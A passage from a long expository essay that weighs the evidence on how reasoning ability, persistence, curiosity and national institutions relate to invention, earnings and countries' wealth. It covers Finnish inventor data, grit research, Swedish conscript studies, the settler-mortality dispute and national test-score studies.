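Parents might raise both their sons' scores and their chances of inventing. To check this, Aghion and colleagues compared about 82,000 brothers born no more than three years apart, who share most of their upbringing and many of their genes. The effect of a top-5% score fell only from 3.5 to 3.2 points, so the family background that brothers share explains little of the link between scores and invention. Brothers can still differ in persistence or curiosity, which the Finnish data don't measure. If those traits go with higher scores, they account for some of the 3.2 points.

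### How the controls change the credit

The full model accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in who becomes an inventor, so nobody could use these data to pick out future inventors with any confidence. Ability and family can still matter a lot, because explained variation is almost always tiny when the outcome is a rare event. For example, 5.1% of the men in the top 5% became inventors, compared with 1.1% of everyone else. The first rate is more than four times the second, yet dividing the men into these two groups explains only about 0.6% of the variation.

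Of the variation in who became an inventor that the model could attribute to particular factors, the test score accounted for 66%, parents' education for 16%, and parents' income and occupational status for about 2% each. For becoming a doctor, the score accounted for only 8% and parents' education for 40%. For becoming a lawyer, the shares were 5% and 53%. Invention seems to depend more on reasoning ability than other prestigious careers do, at least in a country where university is free.

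*Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft by the same economists, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its model also included each man's own education, which accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, while IQ accounted for 16.8%. The samples differed too, but including education probably explains most of the difference in results. Clever people tend to stay in education longer and learn more science, which is one way cleverness leads to inventions. Once the model includes education, IQ's share reflects only what IQ adds among men with similar schooling.

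The draft also reports that IQ accounted for 52.2% of the explained variation in education. If we reassign that share of education's contribution to IQ, IQ's total rises from 16.8% to about 59%, not far from the 66% in the later version. This calculation is rough, since shares of explained variation don't carry over exactly from one model to another, but it suggests that the two versions' results are broadly consistent.

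The version that leaves out education is the right one for predicting what happens when people become more able and their education adjusts, while the version that includes it is right if education stays the same. Neither version gives a share for persistence, and some of education's 81.7% may well reflect it, because finishing a doctorate takes persistence as well as ability.

Aghion and colleagues also estimated that the share of men who became inventors would rise to about 2.8 times its actual level if every man had a test score in the top tenth, and to 1.3 times if every man had a father in the top tenth of incomes. The first estimate is the closest the Finnish study comes to a marginal return to intelligence for a whole society, but it assumes that what held for individuals would hold for everyone at once. Firms would need enough research jobs for the extra inventors, and people who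 now compete for the same patents would need to find different things to invent.

There is some direct evidence that ability and circumstances are complements. A high test score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor more if his father was richer. Aghion and colleagues infer from this that some very able men from poorer families never become the inventors they could have been, even in a country with free education and low inequality.

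### Growing up near inventors

A father's education may help partly by showing a child what inventors do. In Finland, a father with a degree in science or engineering raised his son's chance of inventing by 0.9 points on top of the effects of the father's level of education and the son's own score.

Bell, Chetty and colleagues studied this kind of exposure in the United States by linking patents to tax records and, for some children, school test scores. Aghion and colleagues, who worked in parallel with them, list parents' income and occupation, race, gender and childhood neighbourhood among the factors they found important. Children from areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and tended to invent in the same technologies. Among adults living in Boston, for example, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis,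 which has many medical device makers, in medical devices.

Reasoning ability can't easily explain that pattern. If children in Silicon Valley were simply cleverer, they should patent more in every field, including medical devices. They more likely learned about computing from the people around them, or met people who could help them enter the field. But families choose where to live, and parents who work in computing may pass on an interest in it wherever they are. If the apparent effect of exposure is real, a child's surroundings influence both whether they invent and what, and more ability would not fully replace that influence.

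### The dispute over top earners

Income is a poorer measure of progress than patents, since people can become rich without discovering anything. Researchers have still used it to study whether the most successful people are also the most able, with conflicting results in register data from two neighbouring countries.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a conscription test. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. In Finnish data, however, the economist Marko Terviö found that average ability kept rising among the highest earners.

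The top 1% of 59,000 men is about 590 people, so a small dip among them is weak evidence on its own. The two results might also differ because the researchers measured income or ability differently, or because the countries' labour markets differ. Until someone explains the disagreement, the Swedish plateau isn't a safe basis for general claims about success.

Even a real plateau would not show that ability stops helping people earn more. Suppose that among 900 ordinary people, 10% earn a good salary and 1% become rich, and that 100 very able people are three times as likely to reach either level. Then 90 ordinary and 30 very able people earn good salaries, and 9 ordinary and 3 very able people become rich. The very able make up a quarter of both groups, so average ability is the same in both, even though being very able triples a person's chance of becoming rich.

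## Measurements of persistence, ambition and curiosity

The Finnish data covered reasoning but not persistence or curiosity. Researchers trying to measure character usually ask people to describe themselves, ask an interviewer to judge them, or look at what they have done. All three methods are cruder than an IQ test.

### Questionnaires, interviewers and past behaviour

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. The short version of the best-known persistence scale, by the psychologists Angela Duckworth and Patrick Quinn, has eight statements, such as "I am diligent" and "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one". People rate how well each describes them, from 1 to 5. These ratings can be misleading. A student at a demanding university may call herself lazy because she compares herself with her classmates. A job applicant has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and can raise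 his score by doing so, which he couldn't do on an IQ test.

An interviewer can ask follow-up questions. The Swedish army had a psychologist interview every conscript for about 25 minutes and rate how well he would cope with military service. According to Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, the army preferred interviews to questionnaires partly because an intelligent psychopath might work out which answers would get him a command. But psychologists often disagree about the same man. Using data on twins, Lindqvist and Vestman estimated the reliability of the interview score at 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the army's reasoning test, where 1 means no random error. The psychologists also saw each man's test results beforehand, which seems to have slightly raised their ratings of the cleverer men.

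Past behaviour is harder to fake. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt, 2019) describes a study in which raters looked for signs of persistence in the résumés of new teachers. Their ratings predicted which teachers would last the school year and teach effectively, while the teachers' university grades and entrance test scores did not. But things other than persistence also affect behaviour. A student who spent six years in an orchestra may have been persistent, but probably also had parents who could pay for lessons. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that objective tests of such traits were still lacking, and that Duckworth was working on new ones.

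### Grit and its critics

Duckworth defines *grit* as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. It has two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest. In her first studies, grit accounted for about 1.4% to 6.3% of the variation in success, according to the review *Beyond Passion and Perseverance* (Datu, 2021). She made a stronger claim in a 2013 TED talk, where she presented grit as the characteristic that had emerged as a significant predictor of success, ahead of IQ, social intelligence and health.

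Duckworth's most famous evidence comes from West Point, the American military academy. She and Quinn wrote in 2009 that cadets one standard deviation above average in grit were "99% more likely to complete summer training". About 95% of all cadets completed it, compared with 98% of the grittiest, according to NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016). The 99% referred to the odds of completing the training. A 95% completion rate means odds of 19 to 1, and doubling them to 38 to 1 raises the rate only to about 97%. Doubling the odds also cuts the number of dropouts by about half, which an army might care about a good deal.

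Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues later combined data on more than 10,000 cadets in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (2019). Cognitive ability predicted academic and military grades. Grit was the strongest predictor of completing the initial training and of graduating, according to a summary by Tang, Wang and colleagues in *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* (2020). Cadets with higher cognitive ability also tended to have less grit. This negative correlation could easily be collider bias, since West Point selects applicants for several qualities at once. In research on broader groups, grit and cognitive ability are almost unrelated.

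The outcomes that grit predicts best are also unusually favourable to it. *The grit effect* tested it on a 24-day selection course for American special forces, from which about half of the candidates voluntarily withdraw. When people fail mainly by quitting, a measure of the tendency not to quit ought to predict success. Grit predicts other outcomes at West Point much less well. A study of 2,558 cadets there, listed in the review *The relationship between grit, resilience and physical activity*, found a correlation of only 0.09 between grit and physical performance scores.

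*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined results from 88 samples with 66,807 people. The correlation between grit and academic performance was about 0.18, so grit accounted for about 3% of the variation in performance. For comparison, NPR gives a correlation of about 0.50 between SAT scores and university performance, which corresponds to 25% of the variation.

Credé and colleagues also argued that grit was mostly a new name for conscientiousness, a long-established personality trait covering organisation, self-control and hard work. The two correlated at 0.84. *Associations of growth mindset, grit, and self-compassion with subjective vitality*, a recent study of university physical education, still cites that figure. When Credé and colleagues adjusted for conscientiousness, overall grit didn't improve predictions of academic performance. Perseverance of effort still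 improved them, but consistency of interest didn't. Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit* adds that many of the studies Duckworth cites never compared grit with conscientiousness.

Duckworth conceded much of this. She told NPR that she should have described the West Point result differently, but that the tables in the paper were correct and she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. She agreed that the effect of grit was small to medium, and her own 2007 estimate of the correlation had been 0.20. She accepted that grit belonged to "the conscientiousness family" but said that it had predictive power of its own and that some attempts to teach it had worked in experiments. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether grit deserves a separate name and whether schools can increase it.

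### Small correlations and extreme achievement

Persistence could still decide who makes great discoveries, as Cox's ratings of eminent people seemed to suggest. A correlation of 0.18 doesn't rule this out, because these studies measure persistence badly and mostly cover ordinary outcomes such as grades.

Suppose scores on a questionnaire taken at 18 correlate at 0.40 with how hard people actually work over the next 30 years, and how hard they work correlates at 0.45 with what they achieve. If the questionnaire predicts achievement only through that work, its correlation with achievement will be just 0.18 (0.40 × 0.45). The 0.40 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.

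Tang and colleagues think the result is weak partly because only one of the scale's eight statements mentions goals. People can persist at one goal and give up easily on another. In one study that Tang and colleagues cite, student athletes reported a lot of grit in sport but little at school, and only their school grit helped to predict their grades. In their own study of 549 Finnish teenagers, about 17% combined high perseverance with a strong commitment to an academic goal. This group had the best grades, even after adjusting for conscientiousness. But more than a third of its members had left the group a year later, so a single questionnaire is a poor guide to what someone will do over a career.

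Small effects can also add up. Suppose persistence has a correlation of 0.18 with what a scientist achieves in one year, and everything else is luck that is independent from year to year. Over 20 years most of the luck would average out, and persistence would have a correlation of about 0.63 with the scientist's total achievement. But if half of the remaining variation in yearly achievement came from lasting advantages, such as ability or a good laboratory, the correlation would be only about 0.24. Reasoning ability also lasts for decades, so its effects can accumulate in the same way.

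These arguments explain how persistence could matter far more than the grit studies suggest, but they aren't evidence that it does. Many grit studies also use highly selected groups, such as West Point cadets and spelling bee contestants, which may have weakened the correlations by restricting the range of scores.

Studies of grit and career success have produced mixed results. In a sample of 2,246 German workers, Lechner and colleagues found that grittier people had somewhat higher incomes and more prestigious jobs, after adjusting for cognitive ability. But they also cite a large Japanese survey in which grit was unrelated to income, and a comparison of 19 countries that found a relationship between the two in only a minority of them.

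### What Swedish employers paid for

The Swedish interviews give better evidence about careers, because the army rated nearly all young men before they started work. Lindqvist and Vestman linked the scores of 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974 to their wages and benefits in 2006. The table shows, in log points (roughly percentages), how much higher wages were for men who scored one standard deviation higher.

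| What the comparison takes into account | Reasoning test | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Family background, region and similar | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| The same, corrected for random error in the scores | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Background, education and work experience | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| The same, corrected for random error in the scores | 4.9 | 7.8 |

Reasoning ability appears to matter more in the first row only because the army measured it more accurately. Adding education to the model reduces the effect of reasoning much more than that of character, because the reasoning score predicted getting a degree almost four times as strongly. Controlling for education hid part of the effect of ability in the Finnish study too.

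Character mattered most at the bottom of the labour market. At the tenth percentile of earnings, the interview score had two and a half to four times the effect of the reasoning score, and men with low interview scores were more likely to be unemployed. Reasoning mattered more above median earnings and had the higher return in skilled jobs without management duties, while the interview score had the higher return among managers and unskilled workers. Lindqvist and Vestman concluded that men need a certain level of non-cognitive ability to avoid failure, but that cognitive ability is at least as important for success.

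They also found that the two traits were complements. One standard deviation more reasoning ability raised wages by about 8.7 log points for a man with an average interview score, and by about 10.1 for a man whose interview score was one standard deviation above average. If the traits' effects on wages had only multiplied, the percentage gain would have been the same for both men, so the traits reinforced each other slightly more than that.

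These returns changed within a generation. *The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018) followed wages from 1992 to 2013 for men aged 38 to 42. In the private sector, the return to one standard deviation on the interview roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%, while the return to reasoning ability fell somewhat after 2000. The increase was largest among the best-paid tenth, which suggests that character does more than keep people out of trouble. Scores were standardised within each birth year, so the doubling reflects a change in what employers rewarded. It was linked to investment in information technology and to firms moving work abroad. One explanation is that computers and foreign workers could take over some reasoning tasks more easily than the work of coordinating people.

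That explanation has little to do with persistence. The interview score also covered social skills, emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility, and the published version of the study, *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), describes the score as a measure of teamwork and leadership. One of the score's four components included focus and perseverance, but Lindqvist and Vestman found that all four predicted wages about equally well. The Swedish data therefore show that employers value something besides reasoning, but not that it is mainly persistence.

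### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, looked directly at scientists who carried on after a failure. They studied junior researchers who had applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a grant worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Among those who scored close to the cut-off, 561 won the grant and 623 missed it. The two groups had been similar beforehand on 11 characteristics, including publications and citations, so luck largely determined who got the grant.

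Applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant but kept applying published as many papers as the winners, despite each receiving about $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years. Their papers were also cited more. Over those five years, 16.1% of them ranked in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The loss of weaker scientists after rejection does not explain the near-miss group's whole lead over the narrow winners. A near miss did give a researcher about a 13% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good, so Wang and colleagues removed winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed those with the most papers and the fewest hits, which made the remaining winners look about as good as possible, but the near-miss group was still ahead. To check whether winning had made the narrow winners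 complacent, they also compared the near-miss group with clear winners, who had been stronger before the decision. Over the next ten years, the near-miss scientists did about as well as the clear winners.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. Some of the tests treat every paper as a separate observation, although papers by the same scientist tend to do similarly well. An analysis designed to isolate the effect of falling just below the cut-off gave p-values of 0.041 and 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. When the weakest winners were removed, the difference in hits per scientist was no longer significant.

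Wang and colleagues didn't measure persistence either. They checked whether the near-miss scientists had found better collaborators, changed direction or moved to other institutions, and none of this explained the gap. They suggest that greater effort or grit might explain it. Reviewers' criticism may also have improved the next proposal. Because the study compares people who carried on with people who won, we can't learn from it what those who left would have achieved if they had stayed. The study is good evidence that an early failure needn't hold back a capable scientist who continues, but weaker evidence that failure makes such scientists better.

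### Curiosity and ambition

Researchers know much less about how curiosity and ambition affect major achievements, partly because psychologists measure curiosity under several names. *Openness to experience*, one of the five broad dimensions of personality, covers interest in ideas, art and new experiences. *Need for cognition* is a narrower trait, the enjoyment of hard thinking. Creative people tend to score high on openness, and Simonton counted it among the traits on which genius depends. But people who have already succeeded in creative work have had more opportunity and reason to explore new ideas, so their scores may partly reflect their success. A convincing test would measure curiosity and reasoning in a large group of people before their careers begin, then count their inventions or discoveries.

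Curiosity is also hard to separate from the other traits. People who find difficult problems easy have more reason to enjoy them, so a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking may partly measure ability. Curiosity overlaps with persistence too. Lechner and colleagues cite a genetic study in which grit and need for cognition both reflected a common "character" factor, and genes accounted for 69% of the variation in that factor.

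Yet curiosity can also lower a person's grit score. A scientist who drops one project because another has become more interesting scores lower for consistency of interest. In a study of Austrian entrepreneurs, those with more perseverance ran more successful firms, mainly because the firms were more innovative, while those with more consistent interests ran less innovative firms. The effects were small and the entrepreneurs rated their own firms, so the evidence is only suggestive, but consistency may predict so little on average because sticking to one interest helps in some kinds of work and hinders in others.

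The nearest standard measure of ambition is *need for achievement*, the drive to put effort into activities that bring rewards. Datu distinguishes it from grit, which may not need rewards or feedback. The elite science students who later became leaders described themselves as more self-confident and dominant, which may be a sign of ambition but could also reflect earlier success. Other researchers ask people what they hope to achieve. Tang and colleagues asked Finnish students what highest degree they expected to get, and the answers varied with the students' persistence and commitment to academic goals. But teenagers may expect to get a university degree because they have good grades and parents who went to university, rather than because they are ambitious.

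## Comparisons between countries: institutions and average test scores

Studies of Finnish conscripts, West Point cadets and gifted American teenagers can't show how much rules matter, because the people they compared all lived under much the same rules. To study that, economists compare countries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) reports in *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich* that the richest fifth of countries have around 30 times the income of the poorest fifth. Some economists attribute such gaps to institutions, and others to the skills that tests measure.

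### Divided nations

Korea was a single Japanese colony until 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union divided it. According to Johnson's *Nobel Lecture* (2025), people on both sides shared a language and a history and had roughly similar incomes. South Korea developed a market economy and, in the 1980s, became a democracy. In the North, one family has held power and allowed very little private business. Output per person in the South is now about 45 times its 1946 level, while in the North it has not risen for decades. South Korea's central bank estimates that the average income in the North was about 3.6% of the South's in 2025, a gap of about 28 to 1 (The Korea Times, 2026). Any figure for North Korea is rough, but even if the North's average income were twice this estimate, the South's would still be about 14 times as high.

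Germany's division lasted only four decades and left a smaller gap. In 1991, the year after reunification, output per person in the East was a little over two-fifths of the West's, according to German government figures that count Berlin as part of the East. By the late 2010s it was about three-quarters. The 1991 figure was low partly because East German industry collapsed when it suddenly had to compete with the West's.

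The populations of East and West Germany were less alike than people often assume. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) showed that the two regions already differed before the war, for example in the size of the working class. About a fifth of East Germans also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and emigrants are rarely a random sample of a population.

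Even so, nobody has plausibly explained the Korean gap without including how the two states govern. The gap is strong evidence that bad institutions can keep a capable population extremely poor. It doesn't show that ability is unimportant, because the two populations started with about the same amount of it. It also doesn't show which rules caused the gap, because the two Koreas differ in property law, trade, political freedom and military spending all at once. The effect of replacing a totalitarian state with a market economy is also a poor guide to what a better patent office would do for a country that is already rich.

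### Using settlers' deaths to isolate the effect of institutions

Countries with secure property rights and honest courts tend to have high incomes, but this correlation is hard to interpret. Rich countries can afford better courts, and climate or culture might affect both courts and incomes. The analysts who rate each country's institutions also know which countries are rich, which may influence their ratings.

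*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) tried to avoid these problems with an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that change. If the outcome varies with the instrument, the suspected cause must affect the outcome. The instrument was the death rate that European settlers could expect in each colony.

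The argument starts from where Europeans were willing to live. British soldiers died at a rate of about 9 per 1,000 a year in New Zealand, 15 in Britain and 483 in Sierra Leone, according to figures Johnson gives. Where Europeans could settle safely, they came in large numbers and demanded the courts, property rights and elected assemblies they would have had at home. Johnson stresses that they seldom extended these rights to indigenous people. In deadly places, the colonial powers sent few people and set up "extractive" governments to remove as much wealth as possible. Both kinds of government tended to outlast colonial rule.

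The method works only if the diseases that killed settlers don't also explain why some countries are poor today. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the deaths, and adults who had grown up locally were largely immune to them. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that local soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, compared with 70 to 170 for British soldiers there.

They measured institutions by a rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe investors were from having a government seize their property. Among 64 former colonies, a rate of settler deaths 2.7 times as high (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) went with a rating about 0.61 points lower. It also went with a fall of about 0.57 in the logarithm of income per person, which means that income was about 43% lower. If the deaths affected income only through institutions, the 0.61 points must account for that whole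 fall, so a full point is worth

0.57 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.93

The published estimate is 0.94, which means each extra point multiplies income by about 2.6. Nigeria's rating was 5.6 and Chile's was 7.8. By this estimate, institutions as good as Chile's would eventually make Nigeria roughly eight times as rich. Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. In an earlier draft, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions. As with smoking and drinking, that share wouldn't limit the contribution of skills to the remaining quarter.

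A simple comparison of ratings and incomes, without the settler deaths, gives only 0.52 per point. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is too low because the ratings are a crude measure of what matters. But the larger figure could also be too high, because the division above attributes to institutions all of the income difference that goes with settler deaths, including any that has another cause. The estimate changed little when Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for climate, religion or the share of the population with European ancestry. It fell to about 0.69 when they adjusted for present-day malaria and to 0.58 when they left out the African countries, and within Africa alone it was not statistically significant.

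Johnson repeated the analysis with 2023 incomes and found nearly the same relationship between settler deaths and income as in 1995.

### The dispute over the mortality data

Few colonies kept good records of how many Europeans died, and the economist David Albouy argued that the study's death rates were too unreliable to support its conclusion. In a working paper, Albouy (2008) pointed out that only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 rates from places they judged to have similar diseases.

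Some of these choices look strange. The rates for Niger, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda all came from French campaigns in western Mali, although Angola and Uganda are thousands of kilometres away. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year, was extrapolated from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of one force in two months. The rate can exceed 1,000 because soldiers who died were assumed to be replaced. The rates for 16 Latin American countries came from the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make bishops comparable with soldiers.

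Albouy's other main objection was that the study mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died of disease much more often. The study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and have insecure property. That would make settler deaths look linked to bad institutions even if they weren't. When Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed rates and adjusted for the kind of source, the link virtually disappeared.

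In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson accepted that some of the highest rates were unrealistic. They capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, the maximum suggested by a leading nineteenth-century medical statistician, and the results became stronger. With the cap, the link held even among Albouy's 28 countries. They also argued that his result depended heavily on one country, Gambia, and that he had been inconsistent about what counted as a campaign.

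The cap is a reasonable way to handle figures like Mali's, especially since caps of 100, 350 and 400 gave similar results. With only 28 countries left, the absence of a significant link isn't good evidence that no link exists. But a cap doesn't correct borrowed rates that are wrong and below 250. The historical records may be too limited to settle the matter.

Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, surveyed 352 researchers, mostly economists who had cited the papers in the dispute. About 51% leaned towards Albouy, 38% towards Acemoglu and colleagues, and 11% were neutral. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited through citations took part, and critics of the original study may have been more likely to answer. The respondents strongly agreed that institutions matter for development, but disagreed about whether data on settler deaths prove it.

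The survey took place in spring 2024. That October, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel memorial prize in economics "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*). The presentation speech credited them with "solid evidence for a causal effect", a stronger claim than many of the surveyed experts would have accepted.

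### The reversal of fortune

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson also have an argument that doesn't depend on records of soldiers' deaths. Among the places that Europeans colonised, those that were richer around 1500, judging by how many people lived in towns, tend to be poorer today. Their 2002 paper called this the "reversal of fortune". It is evidence against the view, held by some scholars, that tropical soils and diseases keep many hot countries poor whatever their laws.

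Johnson compares India and the United States. In 1700, India made some of the world's best textiles, ceramics and steel, while North America had hardly any towns. By the 1890s, the United States was the world's largest industrial power, and India mainly exported farm products. India's latitude hadn't changed, so latitude alone can't explain why it fell behind. Johnson argues that the United States overtook India because American law protected a wide range of people who wanted to start businesses, whereas Britain ran India in its own interest.

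Geography can still matter if its effects change with technology. Coal deposits, for example, are worth little until someone builds steam engines. Advocates of the institutional view reply that the reversal came mostly in the nineteenth century, when industry was spreading and countries needed many people to be free to invest in it. That timing fits their explanation, but it would also fit the view that industry benefited countries with particular natural resources.

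A more serious difficulty is that the inhabitants changed too. In *Persistence of Fortune* (2014), the economists Chanda, Cook and Putterman followed populations instead of territories, by working out where the ancestors of each country's present inhabitants lived in 1500. They found no reversal. People whose ancestors came from more developed places tend to live in richer countries now. This counts against theories of fixed geography, but it doesn't favour institutions in particular, because migrants bring skills and habits as well as ideas about law.

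### Whether settlers brought rules or skills

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues made that argument in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Europeans who settled in Canada or Australia brought their schooling with them and built schools for their children. Settler deaths would then predict income through schooling, even if property law made no difference. When Glaeser and colleagues included both schooling and institutions in the settler-mortality analysis, schooling predicted income but institutions did not.

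They also doubted that the ratings measured institutions at all. An investor's property may be safe because a constitution protects it or because the current dictator happens to leave it alone, and only the constitution is a lasting rule. They found that measures closer to formal constraints on rulers predicted later growth poorly, while a country's level of schooling in 1960 predicted its growth over the next 40 years. South Korea fits their account fairly well, because its rapid growth began under authoritarian governments and full democracy came later. Its history is less of a problem for a broader definition of institutions, because those governments did allow private firms to grow.

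Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson replied in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014) that schooling is itself partly a product of institutions. They used the early twentieth-century presence of Protestant missionaries, who founded schools, as a source of differences in schooling that didn't come from colonial government. The effect of institutions on income remained large, but the effect of an extra year of schooling shrank to roughly the 6% to 10% that it adds to one person's wages.

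They took this as a sign that the earlier, much larger estimates for schooling were wrong. That follows only if education mainly benefits the person who receives it. If educated people also make their neighbours richer, the effect on national income should exceed the effect on individual wages, so a large estimate isn't necessarily wrong. The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how much one person's ability benefits others.

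### Test scores and economic growth

Years of schooling are a poor measure of what people can do, since pupils in some countries learn very little in class. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, 2012) instead combines scores from international mathematics and science tests held from 1964 to 2003 and compares them with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000.

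Countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, after adjusting for initial income and years of schooling. Over 40 years, an economy grows to about 2.2 times its original size at 2% a year and 4.8 times at 4%. Initial income and years of schooling explained about a quarter of the differences in growth, and adding test scores raised this to about three-quarters. With scores included, extra years of schooling no longer predicted growth. Adjusting for trade policy and the security of property reduced the effect of scores but didn't remove it.

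These tests measure both raw intelligence and knowledge that schools teach, so the result doesn't separate their effects. Part of the result may also come from growth improving schools, since fast-growing countries had more money to spend on teachers. Many of the tests took place in the 1990s or later, near the end of the period of growth that the scores were supposed to explain. *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?* (Komatsu and Rappleye, 2017) compared the scores with growth in the years after the tests and found a much weaker relationship.

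Hanushek and Woessmann had some evidence against reverse causation. Among immigrants working in the United States, those from countries with high test scores earned more if they had gone to school in their home country, but not if they had gone to school in America. This suggests that foreign schools taught something employers valued, and that the difference wasn't only due to culture or ancestry. It is good evidence that the skills raise individual wages, but it can't establish that they raise a country's growth rate by as much as 2 points.

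Skills have a substantial but less dominant role in a more recent estimate. *Measuring Human Capital Using Global Learning Data* (Angrist, Djankov and colleagues, 2021) puts test results from 164 countries on a common scale and calculates that human capital accounts for between a fifth and a half of income differences between countries. The range is wide mainly because economists disagree about how much more productive a better-educated worker is.

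### Why a national average might matter more than a person's own score

The economist Garett Jones thinks most of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. In *Hive Mind* (2015), he argues that people's incomes depend far more on their nation's average IQ score than on their own. He and Joel Schneider had earlier estimated that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual, but about 6% higher output per worker for a country. At those rates, a 15-point difference goes with about 16% higher wages for an individual and about 140% higher output per worker for a country.

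Jones suggests several ways this could happen:

- **Saving.** People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so they save more. Their savings pay for machines and buildings that make other workers more productive too.
- **Cooperation.** They are more likely to see that cheating today will cost them tomorrow, which makes contracts easier to keep and corruption easier to control.
- **Voting.** They may know more about economics and choose better policies, and everyone lives under the policies that result.

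The evidence is strongest for cooperation. Jones reviewed experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. He found more cooperation at American universities with higher average entrance scores, but those universities differ in many other ways. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a better-controlled test by grouping participants by their scores on Raven's matrices. When the same pairs played repeatedly, cooperation rose in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring groups.

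How students play a game is weak evidence of how honest a civil service will be. The other two routes have weaknesses too. A country that saves little can borrow from abroad if lenders trust its courts, and better-informed voters make no difference where elections are rigged or not held. If Jones is right, though, good institutions are partly a product of average ability, and studies that treat the two as competing explanations attribute some of the effect of ability to institutions.

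The gap between 1% and 6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because higher income could raise test scores. Suppose that scores had no effect on national income, but that every doubling of income raised the average score by 10 points through better food, clinics and schools. If nothing else affected scores, each extra point would still be associated with about 7% more income. This is close to Jones's figure of 6%, even though higher scores would bring none of the benefits he describes.

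### The quality of national test data

Income almost certainly raises scores to some extent. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised scores by about one to five points. Disease, malnutrition and a lack of iodine in early life lower scores.

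The national IQ figures that Jones and others use have further problems. The best-known collection, in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002) by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, covers 185 countries but has test results for only 81. Lynn and Vanhanen estimated scores for the other 104 from neighbouring or similar countries, much as Acemoglu and colleagues borrowed death rates.

Where test results exist, the people tested may not resemble the population. In a 2022 critique of such datasets, Rebecca Sear noted that a later version of one dataset relied on 19 people for Angola and on children in orphanages for Eritrea. Estimates also depend on which studies are included. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) systematically reviewed the research on sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 82 by British norms, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Even with a good sample, a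 test designed for European schoolchildren may not measure the same ability in people with little schooling.

The errors don't simply cancel out, because samples tend to be worst in the poorest countries, and errors that lower those countries' scores make the link between IQ and income look stronger. International school tests are much better, because organisers use a common method to draw large samples of pupils. But they miss children who aren't in school, and historically few of the poorest countries took part.

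### When institutions and skills build each other

North Korean refugees are shorter on average than South Koreans of the same age, a sign of poor childhood nutrition, which also tends to lower test scores. Someone who compared the two Koreas today without knowing their history would probably find differences in health, skills and institutions, and could argue that any of them caused the income gap. Researchers can narrow down the cause only because they know that the change of government came first.

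There is no equally clear case of two countries keeping the same institutions while the average ability of one suddenly changed. Country comparisons therefore show the effects of institutions better than those of ability, which is part of the reason institutional explanations have been more successful.

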